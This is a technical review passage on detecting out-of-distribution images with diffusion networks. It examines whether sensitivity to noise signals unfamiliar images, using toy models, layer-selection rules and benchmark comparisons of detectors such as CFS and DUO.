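The denoiser's Jacobian is therefore the remaining uncertainty about the clean picture, multiplied by $a/b^2$. A small change in $y$ makes the candidate pictures on one side slightly more plausible and those on the other side slightly less so. This barely moves the candidates' average if they are all alike, but moves it a lot if they lie far apart.

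Javid and colleagues use these identities to motivate sensitivity as an OOD signal. The identities require Gaussian noise and an ideal denoiser, and they describe the output, not an inner layer. They also don't say that uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar pictures. Suppose the training data are one-dimensional and Gaussian with variance $s^2$. The slope of the ideal denoiser is then

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial y}=\frac{a\,s^2}{a^2s^2+b^2},$$

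which doesn't depend on $y$. An input a thousand standard deviations from the mean is exactly as stable as the most typical one. To get a difference, the training data need more structure.

### The two-sheet model

Javid and colleagues supply that structure with a simple model. ID images lie on two parallel sheets, and OOD images lie on the plane midway between them. Both vary in the same way along the sheets and differ only in height. To keep the numbers simple, we place the sheets at heights $+1$ and $-1$ and the OOD plane at 0, and we set $a=1$.

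Now add noise of strength $b$ and suppose that the noisy picture ends up at height $h$. The ideal denoiser has only seen ID data, so it weighs up the two sheets:

$$\text{predicted height}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{h}{b^2}\right),\qquad \text{uncertainty}=1-\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{h}{b^2}\right).$$

At $h=0$ both sheets are equally plausible, so the prediction is 0 and the uncertainty (the variance of the height) reaches its maximum of 1. Far above or below the midplane, one sheet is nearly certain and the uncertainty falls towards zero.

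The table gives averages over the noise, based only on the height. Its last column is the AUROC when the score is the uncertainty from a single noise draw.

| Noise $b$ | Uncertainty, ID | Uncertainty, OOD | Reconstruction error, ID | Reconstruction error, OOD | AUROC, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
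| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Between $b=0.5$ and $b=1$, the ordering of ID and OOD pictures by reconstruction error reverses. With a lot of noise, the denoiser predicts a height close to 0 for everything, which is right for the OOD pictures. Javid and colleagues prove that the average uncertainty, by contrast, is higher for OOD pictures at every noise level between the two extremes, and that the same is true of the squared Jacobian. A score that keeps only the few strongest directions preserves this ordering only if the ambiguity between the sheets is large enough to be among them. With exact averaging over the noise, every OOD picture has a higher score than every ID picture, so the AUROC is 1.

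The uncertainty depends only on the distance from the midplane, so noisy ID and OOD pictures at the same distance are equally sensitive. OOD pictures have higher average uncertainty because they land near the midplane more often. At $b=1$, 38% of them land within half a noise standard deviation of it, compared with 24% of ID pictures.

Whether OOD pictures are less stable therefore depends on where they lie. Suppose they lie at height 3, beyond the upper sheet, instead of in the middle. The denoiser can then assign them to a sheet with little uncertainty. At $b=1$ their average uncertainty is 0.05, compared with 0.45 for ID pictures, so the OOD pictures are more stable, and an exactly averaged score would have an AUROC of 0.

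Javid and colleagues also tested mixtures of two and four clusters in 16 dimensions. The uncertainty in these mixtures combines uncertainty about the clean picture given its cluster with disagreement between the clusters' predictions. In one test with four clusters, as they let each cluster vary in more directions, the AUROC of reconstruction error fell from about 0.61 to 0.30, while that of the uncertainty score stayed near 0.72. However, they again centred the OOD data in the middle of the clusters, the most favourable place for this argument. They acknowledge that the ordering requires assumptions about both distributions.

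The argument applies to real images only if familiar images form separate groups, unfamiliar images fall between those groups, and the noise is strong enough to blur the boundaries without erasing them. If the familiar images are of cats and dogs, an image of a fox could plausibly fall between the two groups, but it is much less clear that an image of a house would.

### How an inner layer can keep what the output loses

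The detector that Javid and colleagues built from this analysis uses an inner layer, although the identities apply to the output. They justify this using the same two sheets. Suppose an inner layer computes the probability that the picture came from the upper sheet, along with the picture's position along the sheets. The output layer then multiplies that probability by the distance between the sheets to get a height.

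If that distance is $1/2$, the multiplication halves the response to a small change in the picture, so the squared response falls to a quarter. In an example with 64 dimensions, the squared sensitivity of the sheet probability is at most 0.031 in the inner layer and 0.0078 at the output. Eight other directions, which describe the position along the sheets, have a squared sensitivity of 0.02 for every picture. A score that adds the three largest components therefore reflects the ambiguity in the inner layer, but at the output it includes only components from these eight directions and is the same for every picture.

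Part of this loss comes from keeping only three components. With all components, the sheet probability would account for up to 16% of the total in the inner layer and 5% at the output, so the output would still carry a weaker signal. The effect also depends on scale. If the sheets were more than one unit apart, the output would amplify the ambiguity instead of shrinking it.

An imperfect output layer can lose the signal in another way. When the sheets are far apart, noisy ID pictures rarely land near the midplane, so a denoiser's flat response there adds little to the training loss. Javid and colleagues construct an output layer with such a flat region, which reverses the ordering at the output without changing the inner layer. They show that the extra error on ID pictures is at most about 0.2% of the squared distance between the sheets when the sheets are 20 noise standard deviations apart.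 At four standard deviations, the bound is 18%, which guarantees little, since always predicting the midplane gives an error of only 25%.

Training also hardly penalises an inner layer whose response is flat near the midplane, so the construction shows that an inner layer can preserve the signal but doesn't guarantee it. Javid and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot identify which features a trained network computes.

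Their measurements on trained networks give some support. For four pairs of datasets, average sensitivity rose more from ID to OOD images in the best inner layers than at the output. For the pairs involving house numbers, the change was positive in those layers but close to zero or negative at the output. They also divided the inner features of CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters. The directions in which test images responded most strongly tended to change the image's closeness to its nearest cluster more than random combinations of the features did. This would be expected if the sensitivity came from ambiguity between groups.

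### Same features, different slopes

If sensitivity only repeated what the features already show, there would be little point in measuring it. Javid and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which it doesn't. ID inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, OOD inputs are uniform on $[2,2.5]$, and the network computes

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{for } 0\le x\le 1,\\ 2(x-2) & \text{for } 2\le x\le 2.5.\end{cases}$$

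A smooth curve joins the two pieces. Inputs of 0.6 and 2.3 both give a feature of 0.6, and the features are uniform on $[0,1]$ for both groups, so a detector that uses only feature values can do no better than guess. But the slope is 1 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, so weak noise with variance $b^2$ produces a feature variance of $b^2$ for ID inputs and $4b^2$ for OOD inputs. Away from the ends of the intervals, enough noise draws separate the groups perfectly.

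The OOD inputs in the example are less stable because the network stretches the OOD range more than the ID range, but nothing in mathematics requires it to do so. If the OOD inputs are instead uniform on $[2,4]$, with $\phi(x)=(x-2)/2$ there, the feature values are still uniform on $[0,1]$ in both groups, but the squared slope for OOD inputs is 1/4. The OOD inputs are then four times as stable as the ID inputs, and a detector that treats instability as a sign of OOD data ranks every pair of ID and OOD inputs in the wrong order. A detector that flagged unusually high or low sensitivity would work in both cases. The stability hypothesis holds only if the network is more sensitive to OOD inputs than to ID inputs, and that has to come from the way the network was trained.

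### Stable because the network ignores the difference

A network could also map every unfamiliar image to the same feature vector. A detector that flags unstable representations would then accept all of these images as familiar.

A related problem is feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as out-of-distribution inputs landing in the same regions of feature space as in-distribution inputs. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied models that judge uncertainty by comparing an input's features with those of the training data. They showed that, without further constraints, training maps inputs far from the training data to the same features as training inputs.

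Collapse always harms detectors that measure distance in feature space, but it harms stability scores only in some cases. In the slope example, OOD inputs have exactly the same feature values as ID inputs but are still easy to detect, because nearby OOD inputs have different features. Stability scores fail when neighbouring OOD inputs all have nearly the same features.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) shows how a classifier can come to ignore a difference between inputs. Its toy problem has two input features, both usually between about $-3$ and $3$, but the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second feature, so it treats $(1, 1000)$ exactly like $(1, 0)$, and noise in that feature has no effect at either point. The two points are equally stable, even though $(1, 1000)$ is far from the training data.

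There is also evidence that networks become less responsive far from their training data. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often converge towards a constant as inputs move away from that data, and this constant tends to be close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. An output near a constant hardly reacts to noise, so this tendency would make outputs for far-OOD images more stable, contrary to the stability hypothesis. It also seems to conflict with Novak and colleagues' finding that sensitivity stayed level along random loops. One difference is that their networks had no bias terms, so doubling every input value doubles the raw outputs, which therefore can't settle at a nonzero constant as the input grows.

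One proposed remedy for collapse is to require distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2))\;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower limit rules out a constant response and the upper limit rules out extreme sensitivity, but neither makes familiar images more stable than unfamiliar ones. The lower limit also cannot hold for every pair of images if there are fewer pooled features than pixel values. With 512 features and 3,072 pixel values, there are always directions in which a tiny change to the image leaves the features practically unchanged. Forcing a network to respond to more changes may also make it represent details that are irrelevant to the classification.

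*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that predict what will happen after an action. Suppose that each unit of distance from a familiar action changes the true outcome by at least 1 but changes the model's prediction by at most 0.1. Two units away, the true outcome has changed by at least 2 and the prediction by at most 0.2. This weak response makes the prediction wrong by at least 1.8, minus any error it already had at the familiar action. An OOD detector based on the prediction may still accept it because it has changed so little.

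### Familiar images that are unstable

Familiar images can be unstable too. In the two-sheet model, sensitivity is highest at the midplane, where noisy ID images can also land. In a classifier, the corresponding place is the boundary between two classes, where $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25. A photo of a dog from an odd angle may be close to that boundary even though it is plainly ID.

The classifier labelled the fox "dog" with 97% probability, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.029 for the fox, compared with 0.24 for a real dog with a probability of 60%. If the raw outputs are equally steep for both pictures, the class probability is about eight times as sensitive for the dog as for the fox. The unfamiliar fox then looks more stable than the familiar dog, so stability measured at the output can repeat the error that made confidence unreliable.

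Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the highest sensitivity were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had a Jacobian many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that a network has classified an image correctly. These images were all ID, so the result concerns errors, not OOD detection.

### When the noise is too strong

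Even where the hypothesis holds, enough noise removes the difference. At $b=3$ in the two-sheet model, the average uncertainties were 0.90 and 0.91, and a single draw gave an AUROC of only 0.52.

Javid and colleagues prove the general version for ID data made up of Gaussian clusters. As $a$ falls to zero and $b$ rises to one, the noisy picture contains less and less information about the original. The ideal denoiser's output approaches the mean of the ID data, and its uncertainty approaches the data's full covariance. These limits are the same for ID and OOD pictures, so the gap in the uncertainty score disappears. The Jacobian shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to $a$.

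In this limit, reconstruction error instead approaches the squared distance between the clean picture and the ID mean, because the denoiser's output is still compared with the clean picture even though its input no longer contains any trace of it. OOD pictures far from that mean have a high error, while those close to it have a lower error than ID pictures and so look more familiar. Sensitivity depends on the clean picture only through its noisy copy, so it works only if the noise leaves some of the picture visible.

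## Can stability tell us which layer to read?

Anyone building a detector from a diffusion network's features must choose which of its many layers to use, usually without any OOD images to test them on. Stability could help with this choice even if it were useless for scoring individual images. Rouzoumka and colleagues use it this way in their detector, Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), which never measures the stability of the images it scores.

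### One noise draw per image

CFS reads a frozen diffusion network, which in the main tests is a U-Net. The network's encoder blocks shrink the picture into increasingly coarse grids, and its decoder blocks enlarge them back into a clean picture. The main version of CFS reads two blocks, one deep in the encoder and one late in the decoder. A smaller version reads only the decoder block.

To set up the detector, you add light noise once to each reference image, run the network, and pool each block into the mean and standard deviation of every channel. You then store the average $\mu_j$ and the variance $v_j$ of each pooled feature over the reference collection. A test image goes through the same steps, again with a single noise draw. If a block yields $D$ pooled features $z_1,\dots,z_D$, its score is

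$$s(x)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{v_j},$$

and CFS averages the scores of its blocks. If a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over the reference collection, a test image with a value of 3 is two standard deviations away, and the feature contributes 4 to the sum. ID images score about 1 on average, and a higher score suggests that an image is OOD.

One draw has no spread, so CFS can't compute the within-image variance of a test image. That variance still affects the score slightly. Suppose feature $j$ would average $m_j$ over many noise draws of the test image, with variance $t_j$. Its expected contribution is then

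$$\frac{(m_j-\mu_j)^2+t_j}{v_j}.$$

The first term measures unusual content and the second measures instability. Suppose that every feature has a content-to-instability ratio of 18. Noise then accounts for 1/19 of $v_j$, and if an OOD image has four times the usual within-image variance, its instability adds only 3/19, or about 0.16, to its score. The score therefore depends less on the test image's own stability when the layer has a high ratio.

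### How the blocks are chosen

Rouzoumka and colleagues compute the content-to-instability ratio for each candidate block on one batch of ID images, then select the encoder block and the decoder block with the highest ratios. The procedure uses no OOD images.

Position in the network narrows the choice before stability is considered, because the shortlist contains at most four blocks from each region. Rouzoumka and colleagues prefer late decoder blocks partly because of a theorem. If the pooled features are Gaussian, with the same covariance for ID and OOD images, then the best separation achievable with an encoder block and a decoder block together is that of the decoder block plus a non-negative amount from the encoder block. But the theorem also holds with the two blocks swapped, so it gives no reason to put the decoder first. The better reason is that the decoder block alone had an average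 AUROC of 0.886 and 0.919 in the two model families they tested, compared with 0.849 and 0.900 for the encoder block alone.

The theorem also assumes that the score accounts for correlations between features, but the CFS score does not. Adding a second block can therefore make CFS worse. For example, if the OOD images raise the decoder score by 1 on average but leave the encoder score unchanged, averaging the two scores reduces the increase to 0.5.

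The rule also weights features differently from the score. Its ratio adds up raw variances, so a few features with large values can dominate it, whereas the score weights every feature equally. For example, if a layer has one feature with a between-image variance of 100 and a within-image variance of 1, and 99 others with 0.01 of each, the ratio is 100.99/1.99, or about 51. That would suggest a very stable layer, even though half the variance in 99 of its 100 features is noise.

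### A comparison on equal terms

Published results for diffusion-based detectors are hard to compare because the detectors often use different networks, noise scales and amounts of computation. Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore ran CFS and four other detectors with the same networks, image preparation and data splits. The networks came from two model families: improved-diffusion, which has a fixed list of noise levels, and EDM, which accepts any noise level. They matched noise levels across the families by signal-to-noise ratio and used $\lambda=5$ for CFS in both. They measured computation by the number of network runs per image, so reading two blocks during one run counts the same as reading one.

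The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, house numbers and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The OOD data for each were the other two plus CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) and a set of textures, which gives 12 pairs per model family. In the main test, all the networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

The four competing methods use the network's output. MSMA records the size of the network's noise estimate at ten noise levels. DiffPath tracks how this estimate changes along a path from light to heavy noise. DDPM-OOD measures reconstruction error from several starting levels. GEPC, an earlier detector by Rouzoumka and colleagues, measures how consistently the network treats a picture and its flipped or rotated copies.

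| Detector | Runs per image | Average AUROC, improved-diffusion | Average AUROC, EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS, encoder and decoder | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 |
| CFS, decoder only | 1 | 0.886 | 0.919 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 |

CFS also did better than MSMA in its worst cases. Rouzoumka and colleagues averaged the lowest AUROC from each of the three ID datasets and got 0.799 and 0.814 for the two-block version, compared with 0.688 and 0.689 for MSMA.

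The size of this lead depends on the setting. With networks trained on faces instead of CIFAR-10, CFS averaged 0.908 on improved-diffusion and MSMA 0.881. The rivals are also reimplementations, and some scored far below their published results. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the reimplemented DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of about 0.13, whereas Javid and colleagues report 0.944. DiffPath's published average on the same 12 pairs, with a face-trained network, is 0.931, nearly tied with the 0.935 that CFS reached with a face-trained network outside the shared protocol. MSMA's published average is 0.945, with a separate network trained on each ID dataset. The shared protocol removes many differences between detectors, but it doesn't ensure that each rival runs as well as it could.

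Another test compared inner layers with the output of a single network, this time a transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. With one run at $\lambda\approx5$, reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.872, 0.874 and 0.891 for early, middle and late blocks. Using any of these blocks instead of reconstruction error made much more difference than the choice of block. Some of the gain may come from having more numbers to compare, since each block supplies 1,024 pooled features and reconstruction error is a single number.

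### How well the ratio predicts a good layer

Across candidate layers, the content-to-instability ratio had a rank correlation with average AUROC of 0.862 in one model family and 0.760 in the other. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the layers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Rouzoumka and colleagues also measured how far the OOD features lay from the ID features on average, in units of the ID variance. This distance correlated more strongly with AUROC, at 0.923 and 0.938, which is unsurprising because it is nearly what the score measures. Computing it requires OOD images, so it can't replace the ratio for choosing a layer.

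Rank correlations don't show how much AUROC is lost by choosing the wrong block. On improved-diffusion, the selected pair of blocks had an average AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.895 for the best available pair. The rule chose the best decoder block but not the best encoder block. On EDM, a better decoder block would have raised the average from 0.916 to 0.922, while a better encoder block would have made almost no difference.

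These losses are small, but the EDM result is weak evidence for the rule. Many pairs of blocks did about equally well there, so a random pick from the shortlist might have come close too. The improved-diffusion result is more informative because the choice of decoder block made a clearer difference.

Changing the scoring method helped more than choosing the blocks perfectly would have. When Rouzoumka and colleagues kept the same blocks but scored each image by its distance to the nearest ID images, the average rose to 0.910 on improved-diffusion and 0.950 on EDM. Distance from a single mean works badly when ID images form separate groups. Suppose a feature is near −1 for half the ID images and near +1 for the rest. The mean is 0 and the variance is about 1, so an OOD image at 0 gets a score of 0 while ID images get about 1. This score makes the OOD image look more typical than any ID image,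 even though its nearest ID neighbour is about 1 unit away.

### Noise level, pooling and seeds

At high noise, CFS did no better than guessing, with the two-block version averaging AUROCs of 0.497 and 0.498. As Rouzoumka and colleagues reduced the noise, the AUROC rose quickly and then levelled off over a broad range in which the picture was stronger than the noise. This fits the stability argument, since the variance between noise draws shrinks with the noise, but it isn't specific to stability, because any detector must fail once the noise has hidden the picture.

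The ratio alone isn't enough to choose the noise level. As the noise approaches zero, so does the within-image variance, and the ratio grows without limit. Maximising it would always lead to zero noise, even though the AUROC stops improving long before that. The ratio is useful for comparing layers at a fixed noise level.

Reading the network at more noise levels made CFS worse. The two-block version averaged 0.868 and 0.902 with two levels, and 0.843 and 0.873 with four. The score gives each level the same weight, so noisy levels dilute the cleaner ones.

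The choice of pooling had a modest effect. On improved-diffusion, using both the mean and standard deviation of each channel gave 0.887, compared with 0.865 for the mean alone and 0.868 for the standard deviation alone. On EDM, the corresponding values were 0.916, 0.908 and 0.905. How unevenly a channel responds across the image therefore adds some information beyond how strongly it responds on average.

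Repeating the evaluation with different random seeds barely changed the averages, whose standard deviation was at most 0.0001. One noise draw per image is therefore enough to measure the detector's average performance, but it may not be enough to score a single image reliably. AUROC averages over many images, so fluctuations in their individual scores mostly cancel. If extra noise made every score less reliable, the AUROC would fall, but it could still be nearly the same for each seed.

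### Where it fails

The averages combine very different results for different reference datasets. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two-block version averaged at least 0.98 when faces were the reference, at least 0.93 when house numbers were, and about 0.75 when CIFAR-10 itself was. The table shows these results and those from networks trained on faces.

| OOD images | Trained on CIFAR-10: improved-diffusion / EDM | Trained on faces: improved-diffusion / EDM |
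|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.524 / 0.468 | 0.907 / 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.635 / 0.665 | 0.602 / 0.618 |
| House numbers | 0.888 / 0.969 | 0.828 / 0.879 |
| Textures | 0.932 / 0.959 | 0.878 / 0.887 |

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 failed to detect celebrity portraits as out-of-distribution when CIFAR-10 was the reference. With faces as the reference, the same networks separated CIFAR-10 pictures from faces with AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.988. This asymmetry would be expected if features vary little among faces and widely among CIFAR-10 pictures. Suppose a feature has the same mean in both collections but a standard deviation of 1 for faces and 3 for CIFAR-10. The average CIFAR-10 picture then scores 9 against the face reference, while the average face scores 1/9 against the CIFAR-10 reference and so looks more typical than most CIFAR-10 pictures.

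Training on faces solved the problem with faces but not with CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's. The decoder-only version did slightly better on that pair but still poorly, scoring 0.687 and 0.697 in the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Near-OOD images were also hard to detect at a larger scale. Rouzoumka and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and tested it on NINCO and SSB-hard, two sets of photographs of objects outside the ImageNet-1K categories. The two-block version had an AUROC of 0.649 on NINCO and 0.525 on SSB-hard, compared with 0.895 on textures. MSMA and DiffPath did worse on all three datasets.

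These failures may not apply to other kinds of network. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used frozen features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, they reached an AUROC of 0.943 without labels. Their detector differs from CFS because it trains a small diffusion model on the features. But its advantage over a simple distance from the ID mean became negligible as the DINOv3 networks grew. For near-OOD images, choosing a better network may therefore matter more than choosing a better layer.

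### Other ways to choose a layer

The content-to-instability ratio is higher for layers that respond differently to different ID images, but detection requires OOD images to produce unusual features. For example, a layer that records only average brightness may have a very high ratio, because brightness varies a lot between images and hardly at all between noise draws. But if ID and OOD images are equally bright, the layer can't distinguish them.

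Javid and colleagues choose a layer by using altered ID images as stand-ins for OOD images. They rotate each image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or flip it upside down, then select the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered copies from the originals. This test would reject the brightness layer, since rotating or flipping an image doesn't change its brightness. But it may be uninformative for images that have no natural upright position, such as many textures or microscope images.

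They use stability only to choose noise levels, and they define it differently. For each level, they compute the sensitivity score of every ID image and divide the standard deviation of these scores by their mean. They keep the three levels with the smallest ratios. Variation between ID images therefore counts against a noise level in their method but in favour of a layer in CFS. The two rules are compatible because theirs applies to final scores, which should be close together for ID images so that OOD images stand out, while the CFS rule applies to features, which should differ with an image's content.

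Neither method does as well as a user could with advance knowledge of the OOD images. In one experiment, Javid and colleagues used images from a single OOD dataset to choose the layer and noise levels, which raised their average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.920. For three of the four ID datasets, these images were faces. The entire net gain came from the three pairs in which faces were also the OOD test images, so knowing about one kind of OOD image did not help with the others. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.769 against faces but fell slightly against CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

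Work on other networks gives the same reason for caution. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed the same type of score at every layer of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They found no single layer that suited every case and no simple rule for choosing one. Early layers were good at detecting corrupted images, while the best layers for new kinds of object tended to come later. Picking the best hidden layer for each OOD dataset in hindsight gave an average AUROC of 0.960 for far-OOD images, compared with 0.912 at the output. In some of these best layers the score was reversed, ranking OOD images as more normal than in-distribution ones, so its direction was also chosen in hindsight.

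*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) studied zero-shot detection, in which the network is not trained on the ID categories. It found that using one intermediate layer instead of the final one brought marginal and inconsistent gains at best.

A rule that uses only ID images always selects the same layer, whichever OOD images appear later. If different OOD images require different layers, no such rule can be best for all of them. The correlations of 0.862 and 0.760 involve averages over OOD datasets, so they show that using the ratio to choose a layer tends to give one that is good on average over those datasets.

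### Why a good layer says little about a single image

These correlations show that layers that are more stable relative to their content detect OOD images better, but they do not directly test the stability hypothesis. The selection rule measures within-image variance only on ID images, so it does not compare their stability with that of OOD images.

A simple example shows how much the two questions differ. Suppose each layer has one feature, $c\,u+\eta$, where $u$ describes the content of the image, $c$ is how strongly the layer responds to it, and $\eta$ is the effect of the noise, with variance 1 for every image in every layer. Let $u$ be Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 0 for ID images and 3 for OOD images. The content-to-instability ratio is then $c^2$.

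| Response to content $c$ | Content-to-instability ratio | AUROC of the CFS score | AUROC of a stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation between the ratio and the AUROC of CFS across layers is 1. Yet a stability score is no better than guessing in any layer, because all images have the same within-image variance. The ratio predicts how well CFS does here because noise blurs the difference in content. This also explains why the AUROC of CFS levels off at low noise. Without any noise it would be 0.97, barely higher than at a ratio of 16.

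CFS could work even where the stability hypothesis is false. Suppose the noise variance in the third layer were 0.5 for OOD images and still 1 for ID images. With enough draws, a detector that treats instability as a sign of OOD data would rank every pair of ID and OOD images in the wrong order, while the AUROC of CFS would stay at about 0.96.

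## Can an image's own sensitivity to noise reveal that it is out of distribution?

The results for CFS don't settle the stability hypothesis. DUO, Javid and colleagues' detector, comes much closer to testing it directly. It measures how strongly an inner layer of a diffusion network responds to small changes in the test image, and treats a strong response as a sign that the image is OOD. But it also adds reconstruction error to the score (the name stands for "dual readouts"), so its headline results don't show how well sensitivity works alone. Javid and colleagues report separate results for sensitivity, which support rather different conclusions.

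### What DUO measures

DUO needs a denoiser trained on the ID images. It scores a picture as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture once, at a fairly low noise level.
2. Nudge the noisy picture along 32 random directions and measure the response of one decoder layer with the finite differences described earlier. This gives 32 response vectors, $r_1,\dots,r_{32}$.
3. Stack the responses as the rows of a matrix $R$ and add up the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^\top$.
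4. Do the same at two other noise levels, put the three results on a common scale, and take a weighted average.
5. Add the reconstruction error, measured at five noise levels, with a weight fixed in advance.

In total, this takes 197 network runs per image.

The eigenvalues describe how the response divides among independent directions in the layer's activations. Together they add up to the total response:

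$$\sum_k \lambda_k=\sum_{j=1}^{32}\lVert r_j\rVert^2 .$$

For small nudges, this total is on average proportional to $\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top)$, the quantity that the within-image variance measures at low noise. DUO keeps only the three largest eigenvalues, so its score also depends on how the response is distributed across directions. Suppose two images both have a total response of 32. If the first image's response is spread evenly over 32 directions, each eigenvalue is 1 and DUO's sensitivity is 3. If the second image's response is spread evenly over four directions, each eigenvalue is 8 and the sensitivity is 24, eight times as high despite the equal totals.

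In the network trained on CIFAR-10, Javid and colleagues found that responses to OOD images were concentrated in fewer directions than responses to ID images. DUO's sensitivity can therefore be high because the response is larger, more concentrated, or both. When they used the total instead of the top three eigenvalues, DUO's average AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.862. Both figures include reconstruction error, and they don't report how the total performs without it, so the exact quantity in the stability hypothesis remains untested here.

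DUO also uses the layer's whole activation map, so it detects shifts in position that pooling would hide. A good result for DUO therefore doesn't guarantee that repeated noise draws with pooled features would work as well.

### Settings chosen from ID images alone

Javid and colleagues use 500 ID images to choose the layer, the noise levels and the weight of the reconstruction error. To choose the layer, they use rotated and flipped copies in place of OOD images. In the chosen layers, the copies tended to be more sensitive to noise than the originals, and sensitivity separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10, 0.82 for faces, 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.69 for house numbers.

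The rule is designed to select a layer in which altered images are *more* sensitive to noise. DUO's results therefore show whether a layer that is less stable for rotated ID images is also less stable for real OOD images, but they don't show that OOD images are less stable in a typical layer.

The final score is

$$S=\gamma z_R+(1-\gamma)z_J ,$$

where $z_R$ is the reconstruction error and $z_J$ the sensitivity, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID images. Let $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ be the amounts by which the two scores rise on average for OOD images, and $\rho$ their correlation on ID images. The gap between the ID and OOD averages, relative to the ID spread, is then largest at

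$$\gamma=\frac{\Delta_R-\rho\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R+\Delta_J)} ,$$

provided that both scores deserve a positive weight. Without OOD images the two rises are unknown, so Javid and colleagues use the rises for rotated and flipped copies instead. For CIFAR-10, the copies raised sensitivity by 2.63 standard deviations and reconstruction error by only 0.44. With a correlation of −0.10, this gives $\gamma=0.21$. The weights for CIFAR-100, house numbers and faces were 0.32, 0.44 and 0.51.

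### Why reconstruction error can favour OOD images

OOD images can be easier to denoise than ID images. Suppose each image is a single number, ID values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The ideal denoiser halves its noisy input, so its average squared error for a clean value $x$ is $x^2/4+1/4$. Averaged over ID values, this is 0.5. If OOD values have mean 0 and variance 1/4, their average error is only 0.3125, because they lie closer to 0 and halving moves them less.

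To see where the advantage comes from, compare this with a denoiser trained on the OOD values themselves, whose error $E^*_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ would be 0.2:

$$\underbrace{E_{\mathrm{OOD}}-E_{\mathrm{ID}}}_{-0.1875}=\underbrace{(E^*_{\mathrm{OOD}}-E_{\mathrm{ID}})}_{-0.3}+\underbrace{(E_{\mathrm{OOD}}-E^*_{\mathrm{OOD}})}_{+0.1125} .$$

The first term on the right is the difference in how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise, and it can be positive or negative. The second is the extra error from using a denoiser trained on the wrong data, which can't be negative if both denoisers are ideal. OOD data have a higher average reconstruction error only if this extra error outweighs how much easier they may be to denoise.

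Plain reconstruction error doesn't identify house numbers as out of distribution for denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Javid and colleagues used an additional denoiser trained on house numbers to estimate how hard the images are to denoise and how much extra error the wrong denoiser adds. House numbers were easier to denoise than CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 pictures, and the extra error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of this advantage. As a result, reconstruction error had an AUROC against house numbers of 0.148 for CIFAR-10 and 0.122 for CIFAR-100.

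Flipping the score's sign would fix both pairs, but it would also lower the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces from 0.827 to 0.173. Measuring error pixel by pixel is also part of the problem. DDPM-OOD, which scores reconstructions by perceptual quality, reached 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers in the same comparison.

### Two detectors that measure the output

Two detectors presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 also use a denoiser's sensitivity, but they measure it at the output. The first, *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimates the three largest eigenvalues of the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean image, which the output's Jacobian reveals.

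EigenScore shifts the noisy image slightly along three directions, measures how the output changes, makes these changes perpendicular to one another, and uses them as the next directions. After a few rounds, the directions settle near those of greatest uncertainty. Repeating this for several noise levels and noise draws takes about 7,000 network runs, or 9.48 seconds, per image, compared with 0.28 seconds for DUO on the same graphics processor.

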